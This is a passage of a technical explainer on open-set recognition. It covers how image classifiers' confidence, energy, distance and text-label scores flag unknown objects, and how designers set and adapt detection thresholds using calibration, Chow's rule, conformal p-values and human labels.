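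Measurements fit this account. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those six classes activate about ten features above a fixed level on average, while images of the other four classes activate only about six. In several other networks, the feature vector also has a smaller norm (length) for unknown classes.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms. If missing features lower the score, a familiar object should look unknown when part of it is hidden. A test with eight known classes and seven unknown ones supports this. The score was the largest logit, which is closely related to confidence, and it separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of 67.1%. Heavily blurring the objects in the known images reduced this to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A robot could therefore mistake a cup half hidden behind a box for an unknown object.

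The same mechanism explains why some unknown objects are missed. A new pattern for which the network has no feature cannot lower any logit, and HYDRA's orange bird may be an example. An unknown object with enough familiar patterns will score high whatever else it has. An image that contains both a familiar object and an unknown one will also score high, because the familiar object supplies all the features needed for a high score.

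If the learned features limit detection, a network that learns more of them should do better. One test used ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten others as unknown. Training on the known classes alone gave an AUROC of 75.7% for the largest logit. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training set, while still scoring only the ten known ones, raised it to 88.6%. The unknown images still activated fewer features than the known ones, so the wider training seems to have improved the familiarity signal without replacing it.

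### Calibration on known classes

Engineers often complain that neural networks are overconfident even on familiar images. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 images but was right on 92.4% of them. *ADS-C* (2026) reports values even closer to 1, with a median confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 network, and attributes such extremes more to the quality of the model than to the number of classes.

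The standard remedy is *calibration*, which adjusts the probabilities so that, of all the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Researchers measure the remaining error by sorting test images into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps:

ECE = Σ_i (n_i / N) |acc_i − conf_i|,

where n_i of the N images fall into bin i, acc_i is the share of them classified correctly and conf_i is their average confidence. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

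A well-calibrated recogniser can still give unknown objects high confidence. ECE is measured on test images that all belong to known classes, so it doesn't depend on how the recogniser scores unknown objects. Suppose a perfectly calibrated recogniser classifies 100 known objects with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If it also classifies 25 unknown objects with 90% confidence, only 90 of its 125 answers at that level are correct, or 72%, but its ECE on known classes is still zero.

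The most common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T, chosen to match confidence to accuracy on known images. With T = 2, logits of 10, 5 and 0 give a confidence of 0.92 instead of 0.99, but confidence falls for both known and unknown objects. If the recogniser has only two known classes, scaling doesn't change the order of objects by confidence, so a threshold adjusted to match would flag the same objects. With more classes the order can change somewhat, but the choice of T uses no information about unknown objects.

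Padhy and colleagues' results show that a better-calibrated network can even be worse at detecting unknown objects. They also tried a version of the one-versus-rest network that bases each logit on the distance between the image's features and a learned centre for the class. Trained on CIFAR-100, it was the best calibrated of their networks on test images corrupted with blur, noise and similar faults, but the worst at detecting unknown images. Its AUROC was 76.7% on CIFAR-10 and 59.7% on house numbers, against 80.0% and 64.2% for plain softmax. They found that it gave low confidence both to unknown images and to known images that it misclassified. Low confidence on the misclassified images improves calibration but lowers AUROC, because those images are known and should score higher than unknown ones.

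Calibration still helps when the object is a cup or a bowl, because it makes confidence a better guide to which label is right. An agent needs other evidence to tell whether the object is on the recogniser's list at all.

### Near and remote unknowns

If confidence measures familiarity, unknown objects that share features with known classes should be the hardest to detect. An MNIST network that Hein and colleagues tested on three increasingly unfamiliar kinds of image illustrates this. Its average confidence on the digits it was trained to recognise was 99.1%.

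| Unknown images | Average confidence | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 88.3% | 37.4% |
| Items of clothing | 65.4% | 97.2% | 12.1% |
| Grey photographs of animals and vehicles | 49.2% | 99.6% | 0.3% |

Letters consist of the same strokes as digits, and at the threshold that accepts 95% of digits, the network also accepts more than a third of letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw a similar pattern in text when they trained a network on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Its confidence separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style. Its average confidence on the blog posts was 93%.

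*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", and grades unknown categories by how many steps separate them from the known ones in a label hierarchy. This scale is useful but imperfect, because a network's features may not match human ideas of similarity. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise and 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs, although people would judge the noise to be less like its training images.

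High confidence is easier to correct on remote unknowns, such as noise, than on closer ones, such as unknown animals and vehicles. Hein and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Average confidence on noise fell to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, and the AUROC rose from 82.7% to 100%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which include unknown animals and vehicles, average confidence stayed at 76.4% and the AUROC changed little, from 85.6% to 85.2%.

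Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, trace the near cases to overlap in feature space. If an unknown object's features fall where a known class's features lie, the classifier treats the object as a member of that class. They note that a popular rule, which sets the threshold at the lowest confidence found on known data, fails on such objects. They also added small random changes to the network's weights and measured how much its output moved. The scores of known and unknown examples separated clearly on data without overlapping classes but mixed on data with overlap.

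Recent measurements suggest that these confident errors are common in practical tasks. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained classifiers on three collections of plankton images, leaving some categories out. The classifiers were highly accurate on the known categories, but on the main collection they gave unknown images an average confidence of 0.71, and 28.0% of these images scored above 0.90. They also repeatedly mistook particular unknown categories for particular known ones, which could lead an ecologist counting plankton to record a bloom that never happened. Similarly, an agent that saw the same unknown object again would tend to give it the same wrong name.

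In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, three of the same researchers (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studied unknown objects that resemble known ones. They used photographs of 200 bird species and 100 aircraft variants, with half of each treated as known, and measured what share of the unknown images scoring at least 0.9 a detector still accepted. On the birds, a confidence threshold accepted 16.3% of all unknown images but 44.2% of the high-scoring ones. On the aircraft, the threshold was strict enough to reject 47.5% of the known images, yet it still accepted 86.9% of the high-scoring unknown ones. An average over all unknown objects can hide these high-scoring errors, which are the ones an agent is most likely to act on without checking.

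A more capable network did not remove the problem. The aircraft result used features from DINOv2, a strong general-purpose image model. When Chen and colleagues used ResNet50, an older network, the detector accepted 48.4% of the high-scoring unknown aircraft, a little over half as many as with DINOv2. This comparison is rough, since the ResNet50 system correctly named and accepted only 10.1% of known aircraft, against 49.5% for DINOv2, and would have been close to useless. The result is also hard to reconcile with the gain from wider training on CIFAR-100, unless one distinguishes the average unknown object from the most deceptive ones. Better features may well improve the overall ranking while making the network more certain about the unknown objects that still look familiar.

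Chen and colleagues' method checks, among other things, whether the image's features are close to those of the predicted class's training images. They compared it on the birds with a confidence threshold set to reject the same share of known images, 41.1%. The method lowered the acceptance of high-scoring unknown birds from 26.1% to 19.8%. It also rejected all of a set of texture photographs, which look nothing like birds. They acknowledge that it cannot distinguish an unknown object from a known class when their features overlap completely, because it uses features that the network has already fixed.

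## Setting the threshold: false alarms against misses

Designers usually have to choose a confidence threshold before the agent has encountered any unknown objects. They have plenty of canonical examples of known objects, so they can measure how often a given threshold would flag a known object as unknown, but not how often it would accept an unknown object as known.

### Cutting at a low quantile

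The usual method for setting the threshold needs only known objects. The designer holds out canonical examples from training, runs the recogniser on them and sets the threshold at a low quantile of their confidences. With 2,640 held-out objects and a target of flagging 5% of known ones, the threshold is the 132nd lowest confidence. Recognisers tend to be more confident about their training images, so a threshold fitted to those would be too high and would flag more than 5% of known objects in new images.

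A threshold set at a quantile of the known objects' confidences adapts to the recogniser. If a network gives almost every known object a confidence above 0.999, the threshold ends up near 0.999. HYDRA's threshold of 0.65 is lower than a 5% quantile would have been, because none of its held-out objects fell below 0.65.

The 5% false-alarm target is a convention, and for many agents it is far too high. Suppose each scene contains 20 known objects and the agent stops for any alarm. If errors are independent, 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% of scenes will have at least one false alarm. Keeping false alarms to 1% of scenes requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per object.

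The miss rate at such a threshold varies widely, and the confidences of known objects don't show how high it will be. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted between 60% and 96% of unknown ones. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives a range of 32% to 91% for the same benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the known classes.

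### Chow's rule and the term it leaves out

A designer who knows what each kind of mistake costs can try to derive the threshold from the costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits this approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let a wrong label cost C_e, let rejecting an object (declining to label it) cost C_r, and let a correct label cost nothing. If p is the probability that the top label is right, accepting the label costs (1 − p)C_e on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper than rejecting when

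p > 1 − C_r / C_e.

If a wrong label costs a household robot's owner £10 in breakages on average, and a question from the robot costs £2 of the owner's time, the threshold is 0.80. By the same formula, HYDRA's threshold of 0.65 would be right if rejecting an object cost 35% as much as mislabelling it.

The rule only needs the recogniser to determine whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The costs of mistakes and rejections can be harder to obtain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes that the two may come in different physical units. A designer then has to decide, for example, how many minutes of delay are as bad as one broken vase.

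Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain that Chow's rule is optimal only if the confidence equals the true probability. They also distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for objects that could belong to several known classes, from *novelty rejection*, for objects unlike anything in training. A model that learns only which label goes with which image supports ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection.

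Chow's assumption fails when there are unknown classes, even if the recogniser is perfect on known ones, because the recogniser calculates its confidence as if every object belonged to a known class. Suppose it labels a vase as a bottle with a confidence of 0.96, and similar images are equally likely to show a known or an unknown object. The label then has a 0.5 × 0.96 = 48% chance of being right. Chow's rule should reject the label at a threshold of 0.80, but an agent that uses the recogniser's confidence accepts it.

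Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the rule that minimises the average cost when some objects are unknown. The agent should flag an image x when

r(x) + (m − h) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > a.

Here r(x) is the expected loss from a wrong label if the object is known, a is the loss from a false alarm, m is the loss from a miss, and h is the loss from correctly flagging an unknown object. π is the share of objects that are unknown, and g(x) is how many times more common an image like x is among unknown objects than among known ones. If π is zero, the middle term disappears and Chow's rule remains.

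In the vase example, with a = 0.2, m − h = 1 and a penalty of 1 for a wrong label, the confidence of 0.96 gives r(x) = 0.04. If one object in 10,000 is unknown, the agent should flag the vase only if such images are more than 1,600 times as common among unknown objects as among known ones. If one object in ten is unknown, a ratio of 1.44 is enough. The right decision can therefore differ between two kitchens with different proportions of unknown objects, even if the image and the confidence are the same.

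In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) reached a rule of the same form and showed that a plain confidence threshold can fail badly. Suppose two objects each have a 45% chance of being a cup. The first has a 10% chance of being unknown, so the recogniser reports 0.45/0.90, or 50% confidence. The second has a 50% chance of being unknown, so the recogniser reports 0.45/0.50, or 90%. A threshold between these values flags the first object and accepts the second, although the second is five times as likely to be unknown. In another of their examples, all the known classes are equally likely, so with four classes the confidence is 25% whether the chance of an unknown object is 1% or 99%.

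These worst cases do not show how often this happens with real images. The AUROCs of 90% or more that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on several datasets suggest that low confidence often does accompany unknown objects. But a designer cannot compute the better rule in advance, because π and g(x) both depend on objects the agent has not yet met. In practice, most designers go back to setting a fixed false-alarm rate.

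### Conformal p-values

The quantile method has a more formal version with a guarantee attached. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study it in detail. Given n held-out known objects and a new object with confidence c, the *conformal p-value* is

p = (1 + number of held-out objects with confidence ≤ c) / (n + 1).

The agent flags the new object if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the designer will accept. If two of 99 held-out objects scored no higher than the new one, p is 3/100, so the agent flags the object at α = 5%. This p means that roughly 3% of known objects score this low, not that the new object has a 3% chance of being known.

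For a known object, the probability that the p-value is α or less is at most α. This follows from ranking the new object together with the n held-out ones. If every order is equally likely, the new object is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. Without ties, its p-value is its place divided by n + 1, so the chance that it is α or less is at most α, and ties only make false alarms rarer.

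This argument holds regardless of the recogniser's quality. A recogniser that assigned confidences at random would satisfy the guarantee by flagging about 5% of known objects and about 5% of unknown ones.

With n held-out objects, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a rule with α = 5% cannot flag any object if n is below 19. An α of 0.05% requires about 2,000 held-out objects.

The condition that every order is equally likely is called *exchangeability*. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it, but an agent's data often do not. A designer learns little about the next cup from a thousand video frames of one cup. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, mention two further difficulties with their method. Objects in the same image depend on one another, and the reference objects came from the detector's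 training images, so they may not be exchangeable with new objects.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of held-out objects that the designer might have collected. For one particular set, Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the true false-alarm rate as

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

With 100 held-out objects and α = 10%, this formula gives a 5.5% chance that the true rate is above 15%. With 1,600 objects and α = 1%, it still gives about a 3% chance that the true rate is above 1.5%. The relative error is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so a low target rate requires many more held-out objects than a high one to reach the same relative error.

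Designers who want more assurance can use a correction that Bates and colleagues developed, which raises the p-values so that the guarantee holds for, say, 90% of held-out sets. With 1,000 held-out objects, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Fewer p-values then fall below the threshold, so the agent misses more unknown objects.

### What a perfect test record can prove

HYDRA's recogniser made no errors on about 2,640 held-out objects. If its true false-alarm rate were f and errors were independent, the chance of this would be (1 − f)^2640, which falls to 5% when f is 0.11%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any false-alarm rate up to 0.11% per object.

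That is a low rate for one object, but the agent checks many. Thirty levels with 20 objects each contain 600 objects, and the chance of at least one false alarm among them could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(600/2640) = 49%.

Even in the ten ordinary games that could open a competition trial, the chance of a false alarm could be 20%, and one false alarm was enough to lose the trial. Reducing the 30-level figure to 5% would require testing about 35,000 held-out objects without an error.

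These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. If errors cluster in a few unusual levels, the same rate per object gives a lower chance of at least one false alarm. But the calculation is valid only if Mohan and colleagues fixed the threshold before looking at these 2,640 objects, and they do not explain how they chose it.

There is much less evidence on misses. Suppose HYDRA did detect all six kinds of novelty in the test, leaving aside the doubt about the orange bird. If the experimenters had drawn the six at random from a large pool of types, and HYDRA would miss a share q of that pool, its chance of catching all six would be (1 − q)^6. This falls to 5% when q is 39%, so a perfect score on six types is compatible with missing 39% of the pool.

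The 60 levels covered only six types of object, so they were closer to six trials than to 60 independent ones. Six successes in six trials put the upper limit on the miss rate at 39%. If the orange bird was one of the six types and HYDRA missed it, the limit rises to 58%. Sixty independent successes would lower the limit to 4.9%, and a designer who wanted to show a miss rate below 5% would need 59 different types without a miss.

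All of this applies only to object types from the same source. A detector that makes no errors on the visually distinguishable objects of Science Birds could still miss any number of unknown objects that look familiar.

### When unknown objects are rare

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one object in 10,000 is unknown, and that a monitor catches 90% of unknown objects and flags 5% of known ones. Among 10,000 objects, it will on average raise 0.9 correct alarms and 500 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

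πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 0.9 / 500.9 ≈ 0.2%,

where d is the share of unknown objects caught and f is the false-alarm rate.

The same monitor would look excellent in many experiments. If one object in five were unknown, as in the main tests by Vishwakarma and colleagues and by Yamada and colleagues, 82% of its alarms would be correct. If one in 100 were unknown, 15% would be correct. AUROC and FPR95 do not change with π, so a designer cannot see this drop from either metric.

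The term "precision" can also mislead. Franc and colleagues count known objects as positive and define precision as the share of *accepted* objects that are known. By that definition, the monitor's precision is 99.999%.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one known object in 11,000 while still catching 90% of unknown objects. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take about 33,000 held-out known objects with no false alarms.

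The monitor raises about 555 false alarms for each unknown object it catches, so its alarms are worth acting on only if a miss does more than 555 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true for a robot that responds to an alarm by taking a second photograph, but it is much less likely for one that stops work and calls a person.

An agent that can check objects in batches can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among all its alarms, called the *false discovery rate*. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m objects, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k objects with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, again on average over held-out sets.

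Rare objects are still hard to find with this procedure. If a batch of 10,000 objects contains one unknown and the limit is 10%, flagging only that object requires it to have a p-value of 0.00001 or less. That takes about 100,000 held-out known objects, and the unknown object has to score lower than all of them. Requiring several alarms in a row also reduces false alarms, but only if the errors are not the same each time.

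### Separate thresholds for different classes

A single threshold spreads false alarms unevenly if the recogniser is less confident about some known classes than others. Suppose the household robot sees cups, bottles, bowls and cans equally often, and cans always get the lowest confidence. A threshold that flags 5% of all known objects will then flag 20% of the cans and none of the cups, bottles or bowls.

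*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues add that mistakes on some classes may be more serious than on others. For example, a robot that crushes cans but only stacks bowls should require higher confidence before labelling something a can.

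To set these thresholds, the designer can group the held-out objects by the label the recogniser gives them and use the same quantile of each group's confidence scores. The groups are based on predicted label because the agent doesn't know the true class of a new object. If the recogniser mistakes a bottle for a can, the agent will apply the can threshold to it, so the held-out objects used to set that threshold should include bottles mistaken for cans. The guarantee then covers known objects that the recogniser calls cans, including those it has misnamed.

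Separate thresholds for each class leave less data for setting each one. HYDRA's 2,640 held-out objects, divided evenly among 13 types, would give about 203 per type. No errors on 203 objects is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%, compared with 0.11% for the whole set. A class with fewer than 19 held-out objects would have too few to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the alternative of recalibrating the confidences so that they behave consistently across classes, then using one threshold.

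Objects can also be usefully grouped by the size and position of their boxes, as well as by class. In driving images, Lee and colleagues found that a single threshold with a target of 5% false alarms flagged between 0% and 36.6% of known objects, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. Their score's AUROC of 94.4% on these images does not show this variation. Ranking each object only against objects with similar boxes, with a further correction for size, narrowed the range to 2.6% to 5.8%.

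### Canonical conditions that drift

A threshold's false-alarm rate applies to the conditions in which the designer collected the held-out objects. If the light fades or the lens gets dirty, familiar objects may score lower, which raises the false-alarm rate even though nothing new has appeared. Suppose the scores of known objects follow a bell curve, and a threshold flags 5% of them in daylight. If dusk lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold will flag 13%, and if it lowers them by one standard deviation, 26%.

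The agent can often notice such drift from its overall alarm rate. When unknown objects are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of objects flagged is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. If that share rises from 5% to 13% in one evening, the cause is more likely to be the lighting than many new object types appearing at once. The designer can then collect canonical cases in the new conditions and set the threshold again.

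If the quantile is recomputed automatically from whatever the agent has seen recently, unknown objects can enter the reference set. If 10% of recent objects are unknown, and all of them score lower than every known object, a 5% quantile will flag only half of the unknown objects, whereas the original threshold might have flagged them all.

*ConfHit* (2026) points to extensions of the conformal p-value that deal with covariate shift. Broadly, these give more weight to held-out objects of the kinds that have become more common. This requires an estimate of how the mix of images has changed, and it cannot help with conditions that are missing from the held-out set altogether, such as darkness when all the held-out photographs were taken in daylight.

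### Thresholds adjusted from human labels

Once the agent is in use, people can label some of the objects it meets, and the designer can finally measure misses. Vishwakarma and colleagues built a method that uses these labels to keep the miss rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%. (They count known objects as positive, so the "false positives" in their title are misses.)

At first the agent flags everything, and a person labels every object. After each label, the method uses the unknown objects found so far to estimate the miss rate at every possible threshold. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and picks the lowest threshold for which the total is at most 5%. The margin shrinks as labelled unknown objects accumulate, so the threshold gradually falls and the agent accepts more known objects without help.

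Once the threshold has dropped, a person would no longer see the objects that the agent accepts, so misses would go uncounted. The method therefore sends a random sample of accepted objects (20% in the experiments) for labelling. Each unknown object found in this sample counts as five, because the sample probably left out four others.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the miss rate stays below the limit at all times once the agent has found enough unknown objects. The proof requires that the distribution of unknown objects stays the same. Changes in the known objects, or in how often unknown ones appear, do not affect the miss rate at a given threshold.

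Finding enough unknown objects can take a long time. This time was measured on simulated scores with a 5% limit on misses. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Share of objects that are unknown | Objects labelled before the first usable threshold | Unknown objects among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 |
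| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 |

The method needed about 354 unknown objects every time. If one object in 10,000 were unknown, a person would have to label about 3.5 million objects before the agent could accept any without help. The approach suits a hospital that already has experts reading scans and sees unfamiliar conditions fairly often, but it would not work for a household robot.

The experiments also used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires, because the theoretical margin is very cautious. Vishwakarma and colleagues tuned the constants in a simulation of coin tosses. With their chosen failure probability of 20%, the theorem takes effect only after about 640 unknown objects, well after the agents in the experiments began to accept objects. The miss rate stayed below 5% in the tests with a fixed mix of unknown objects, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

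If new kinds of unknown object appear, old labels become misleading. One remedy is to use only the most recent unknown objects. With the same settings, though, a window much smaller than 350 objects would never yield a usable threshold. A more cautious remedy is to discard the old labels when the miss rate appears to have changed and start again with a person labelling everything.

Yamada and colleagues extended the method to update the score as well as the threshold. Their system periodically trains a small network on the recogniser's features to separate known images from the unknown ones that people have identified. They report the share of known images accepted while misses stay below 5%, which is a more informative measure of the agent's workload than AUROC. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and a fixed mix of unknown images, both methods kept misses below 5%. When both started from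 the energy score, a summary of all the logits, retraining improved the share of known images accepted by over 40%.

The retrained score was more vulnerable to changes in the unknown images. When these switched from photographs of scenes to CIFAR-100, it at first missed more of them than the fixed score did, because it had been fitted to the earlier kind. As it adapted, misses fell back below 5%. In other tests, misses exceeded the limit when the new unknown images were harder to tell from known ones than the old, but not when they were easier.

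Yamada and colleagues also proved a bound on misses, but for a version of their method that estimates the miss rate only from objects labelled after the latest retraining. The version they tested reuses older labels and has a hand-tuned margin. Both methods assume the person's labels are correct, and Yamada and colleagues leave covariate shift to future work.

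## Other scores: logits, features, outlier training and text labels

The methods for setting a threshold work with any score that tends to be higher for known objects than for unknown ones, so a designer can replace the confidence and keep the rest of the procedure. The alternatives use the logits before softmax, the features before the logits, a recogniser trained on examples of unknown objects, or a comparison between the image and written labels.

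### Logits without the softmax division

The simplest replacement is the largest logit. The *energy score* combines all the logits:

S = log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

Papers usually define energy as −S, so a familiar object has low energy. Both scores use numbers the recogniser has already computed and need no extra data or training.

The logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit minus the energy score, S. The confidence therefore depends on how far the top class leads the others, and not on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 10, 8 and 7 give the same confidence as logits of −10, −12 and −13, but their energy scores are 10.2 and −9.8. The energy score is at least as high as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. The energy score and the largest logit differ most when several classes have high logits.

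The overall level of the logits is informative if unknown objects tend to produce smaller logits, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. But training doesn't control this level directly, because the training loss depends only on the differences between logits. The logits of a ReLU network can also grow without limit far from the training data, and both scores then grow with them.

### Distance to the known classes

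A distance score uses the recogniser's features. The designer runs the trained recogniser on its training images and stores their feature vectors. An object is suspected to be unknown if its feature vector is far from all the stored ones.

The *Mahalanobis distance* summarises the stored vectors by a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around their class means. For an object with feature vector f, the score is

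d = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

The inverse of Σ gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where known objects vary little.

The table compares the scores on three invented objects. The recogniser has only two classes, cups and bottles, and two features, one for handles and one for narrow necks. The cup logit is twice the handle feature, and the bottle logit is twice the neck feature. Cups average 3.5 on the handle feature and 1.2 on the neck feature, and bottles average 1.2 and 3.5. Within a class the two features vary independently, with variances of 0.16 and 0.25.

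| Object | Features (handle, neck) | Logits (cup, bottle) | Confidence | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle (known) | 1, 3 | 2, 6 | 0.98 | 6.0 | 1.25 |
| Vase (unknown) | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 18 |
| Jug (unknown) | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 0.50 | 6.7 | 14.5 |

The vase's distance from the bottle mean is (0 − 1.2)²/0.16 + (2 − 3.5)²/0.25 = 18. The vase has the same confidence as the real bottle because its bottle logit leads by the same margin, but the energy score and the distance separate the two. The jug has a handle and a narrow neck, so both of its logits are high. A confidence threshold would flag it, but the energy score ranks it as more familiar than the bottle. If an unknown object had the same features as the bottle, all three scores would accept it.

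The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a multivariate bell curve and gives all classes the same covariance. Müller and Hein (*Mahalanobis++*, 2025) found that these assumptions fail badly in some strong classifiers. One classifier with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs outside the ImageNet classes. A less accurate one (84.5%) had an FPR95 of 31.3%. In the first classifier, the length of the feature vector varied far more than a bell curve allows, and images with short vectors got small distances whether they were known or not. As a result, it often accepted plain black or single-coloured images, which should be easy to reject.

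This failure is a problem because unknown objects often have weak features. In such a network, weak features help the energy score but make the Mahalanobis distance less useful. To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. A second adjustment, the *relative* Mahalanobis distance, fits another bell curve to all the training images together and subtracts the distance to it.

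The *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance from f to the k-th closest training vector, usually after scaling all vectors to the same length. It requires no assumption about the shape of a class. Its main drawback is the memory it needs. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with about 25 megabytes for 1,000 class means and a covariance matrix.

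### OpenMax and the tails of class distances

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class and computes its probability from distances between logit vectors, using only the ordinary training images to set up the calculation. For each known class, the designer averages the logit vectors of correctly classified images, measures how far each image's vector is from that average, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, for example the top 20. Extreme value theory justifies fitting only the tail, because the largest values in a sample tend to follow one of a few standard curves, whatever the rest of the sample looks like.

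For a new object at distance d from the class average, the fitted curve gives

w = 1 − exp(−((d − a)/b)^c),

where a, b and c are the fitted constants, and w is 0 if d is below a. A typical member of the class has w near 0, and an object farther out than almost all the training images has w near 1. OpenMax moves a share w of the class's logit to the unknown class and applies softmax to all K + 1 logits. The full method does this for several of the top classes, with a smaller adjustment for lower-ranked ones.

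Suppose w is 0.9 for the vase in the table. Its bottle logit falls from 4 to 0.4, and the unknown class receives the other 3.6. With the cup logit at 0, softmax gives the unknown class a probability of 94%. If w is 0.05 for the real bottle, the unknown class receives only 0.3, and the bottle class still has a probability of 97%.

The fit depends on a few extreme images per class, and the designer must choose how many to use without having seen any unknown objects. Like the other distance scores, OpenMax misses unknown objects close to a class average, because they get a w near 0.

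### Training on sample outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's *outlier exposure* changes the recogniser and keeps the confidence score. During training, the designer adds images of objects outside the known classes and penalises the network for preferring any class on them. The loss is

L = E_known[−log p_y] + λ · E_outlier[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k],

where E is an average over images, y is the correct class and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. With four classes, an outlier with equal probabilities adds 1.39 to the average. An outlier with 97% on one class and 1% on each of the others adds 3.46.

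The outliers have to resemble the unknown objects the agent will meet. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the method with training outliers from different classes than the test images. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC of top-class probability from 80.3% to 88.3% for near unknowns, one set of which resembled the training outliers. For far unknowns, such as house numbers and textures, the gain was smaller, from 77.8% to 81.4%, and several methods that used no outliers did better. With 200 ImageNet categories as the known classes, AUROC rose from 83.3% to 84.8% for near unknowns and fell from 90.1% to 89.0% for far ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because they could not easily find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test images.

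Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR images fell by less than half a percentage point. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, in which familiar objects look different. A household robot trained this way might flag more vases as unknown but recognise fewer cups in poor light.

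A designer can instead give the recogniser a class for outliers, but how well this works also depends on the choice of examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of outliers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the outlier class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

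### Similarity to text labels

A vision-language model such as CLIP converts images and phrases into vectors in the same space, so a designer can score an image against class names without training a classifier. Let h be the image vector and t_k the vector for the name of class k, both scaled to length one. The similarity is

a_k = exp(h · t_k / τ),

where τ is a small constant, often 0.01. *Maximum concept matching* divides the largest a_k by the sum over all known names. This is top-class probability with similarities in place of logits, and it has the same weakness on images that match no name well.

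*Negative labels* address this weakness. The designer adds names of things outside the known list, and the score becomes the known names' share of the total similarity:

s = Σ_known a_k / (Σ_known a_k + Σ_negative a_m).

Suppose the image of a vase has products h · t_k of 0.28 with "bottle", 0.25 with "cup" and 0.22 with "bowl". Dividing by τ and exponentiating turns each gap of 0.03 into a factor of about 20, so maximum concept matching gives "bottle" a score of 95%. If the designer adds the negative label "vase", with a product of 0.31, the combined share of the three known names falls to 5%.

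The method works without images of unknown objects but needs a suitable vocabulary. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several vocabularies with eight vision-language models on their 655 off-list ImageNet images.

| Negative labels | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best score from the known names) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from the WordNet dictionary, chosen to be far from every known name | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
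| The correct names of the unknown objects | 13.8% |

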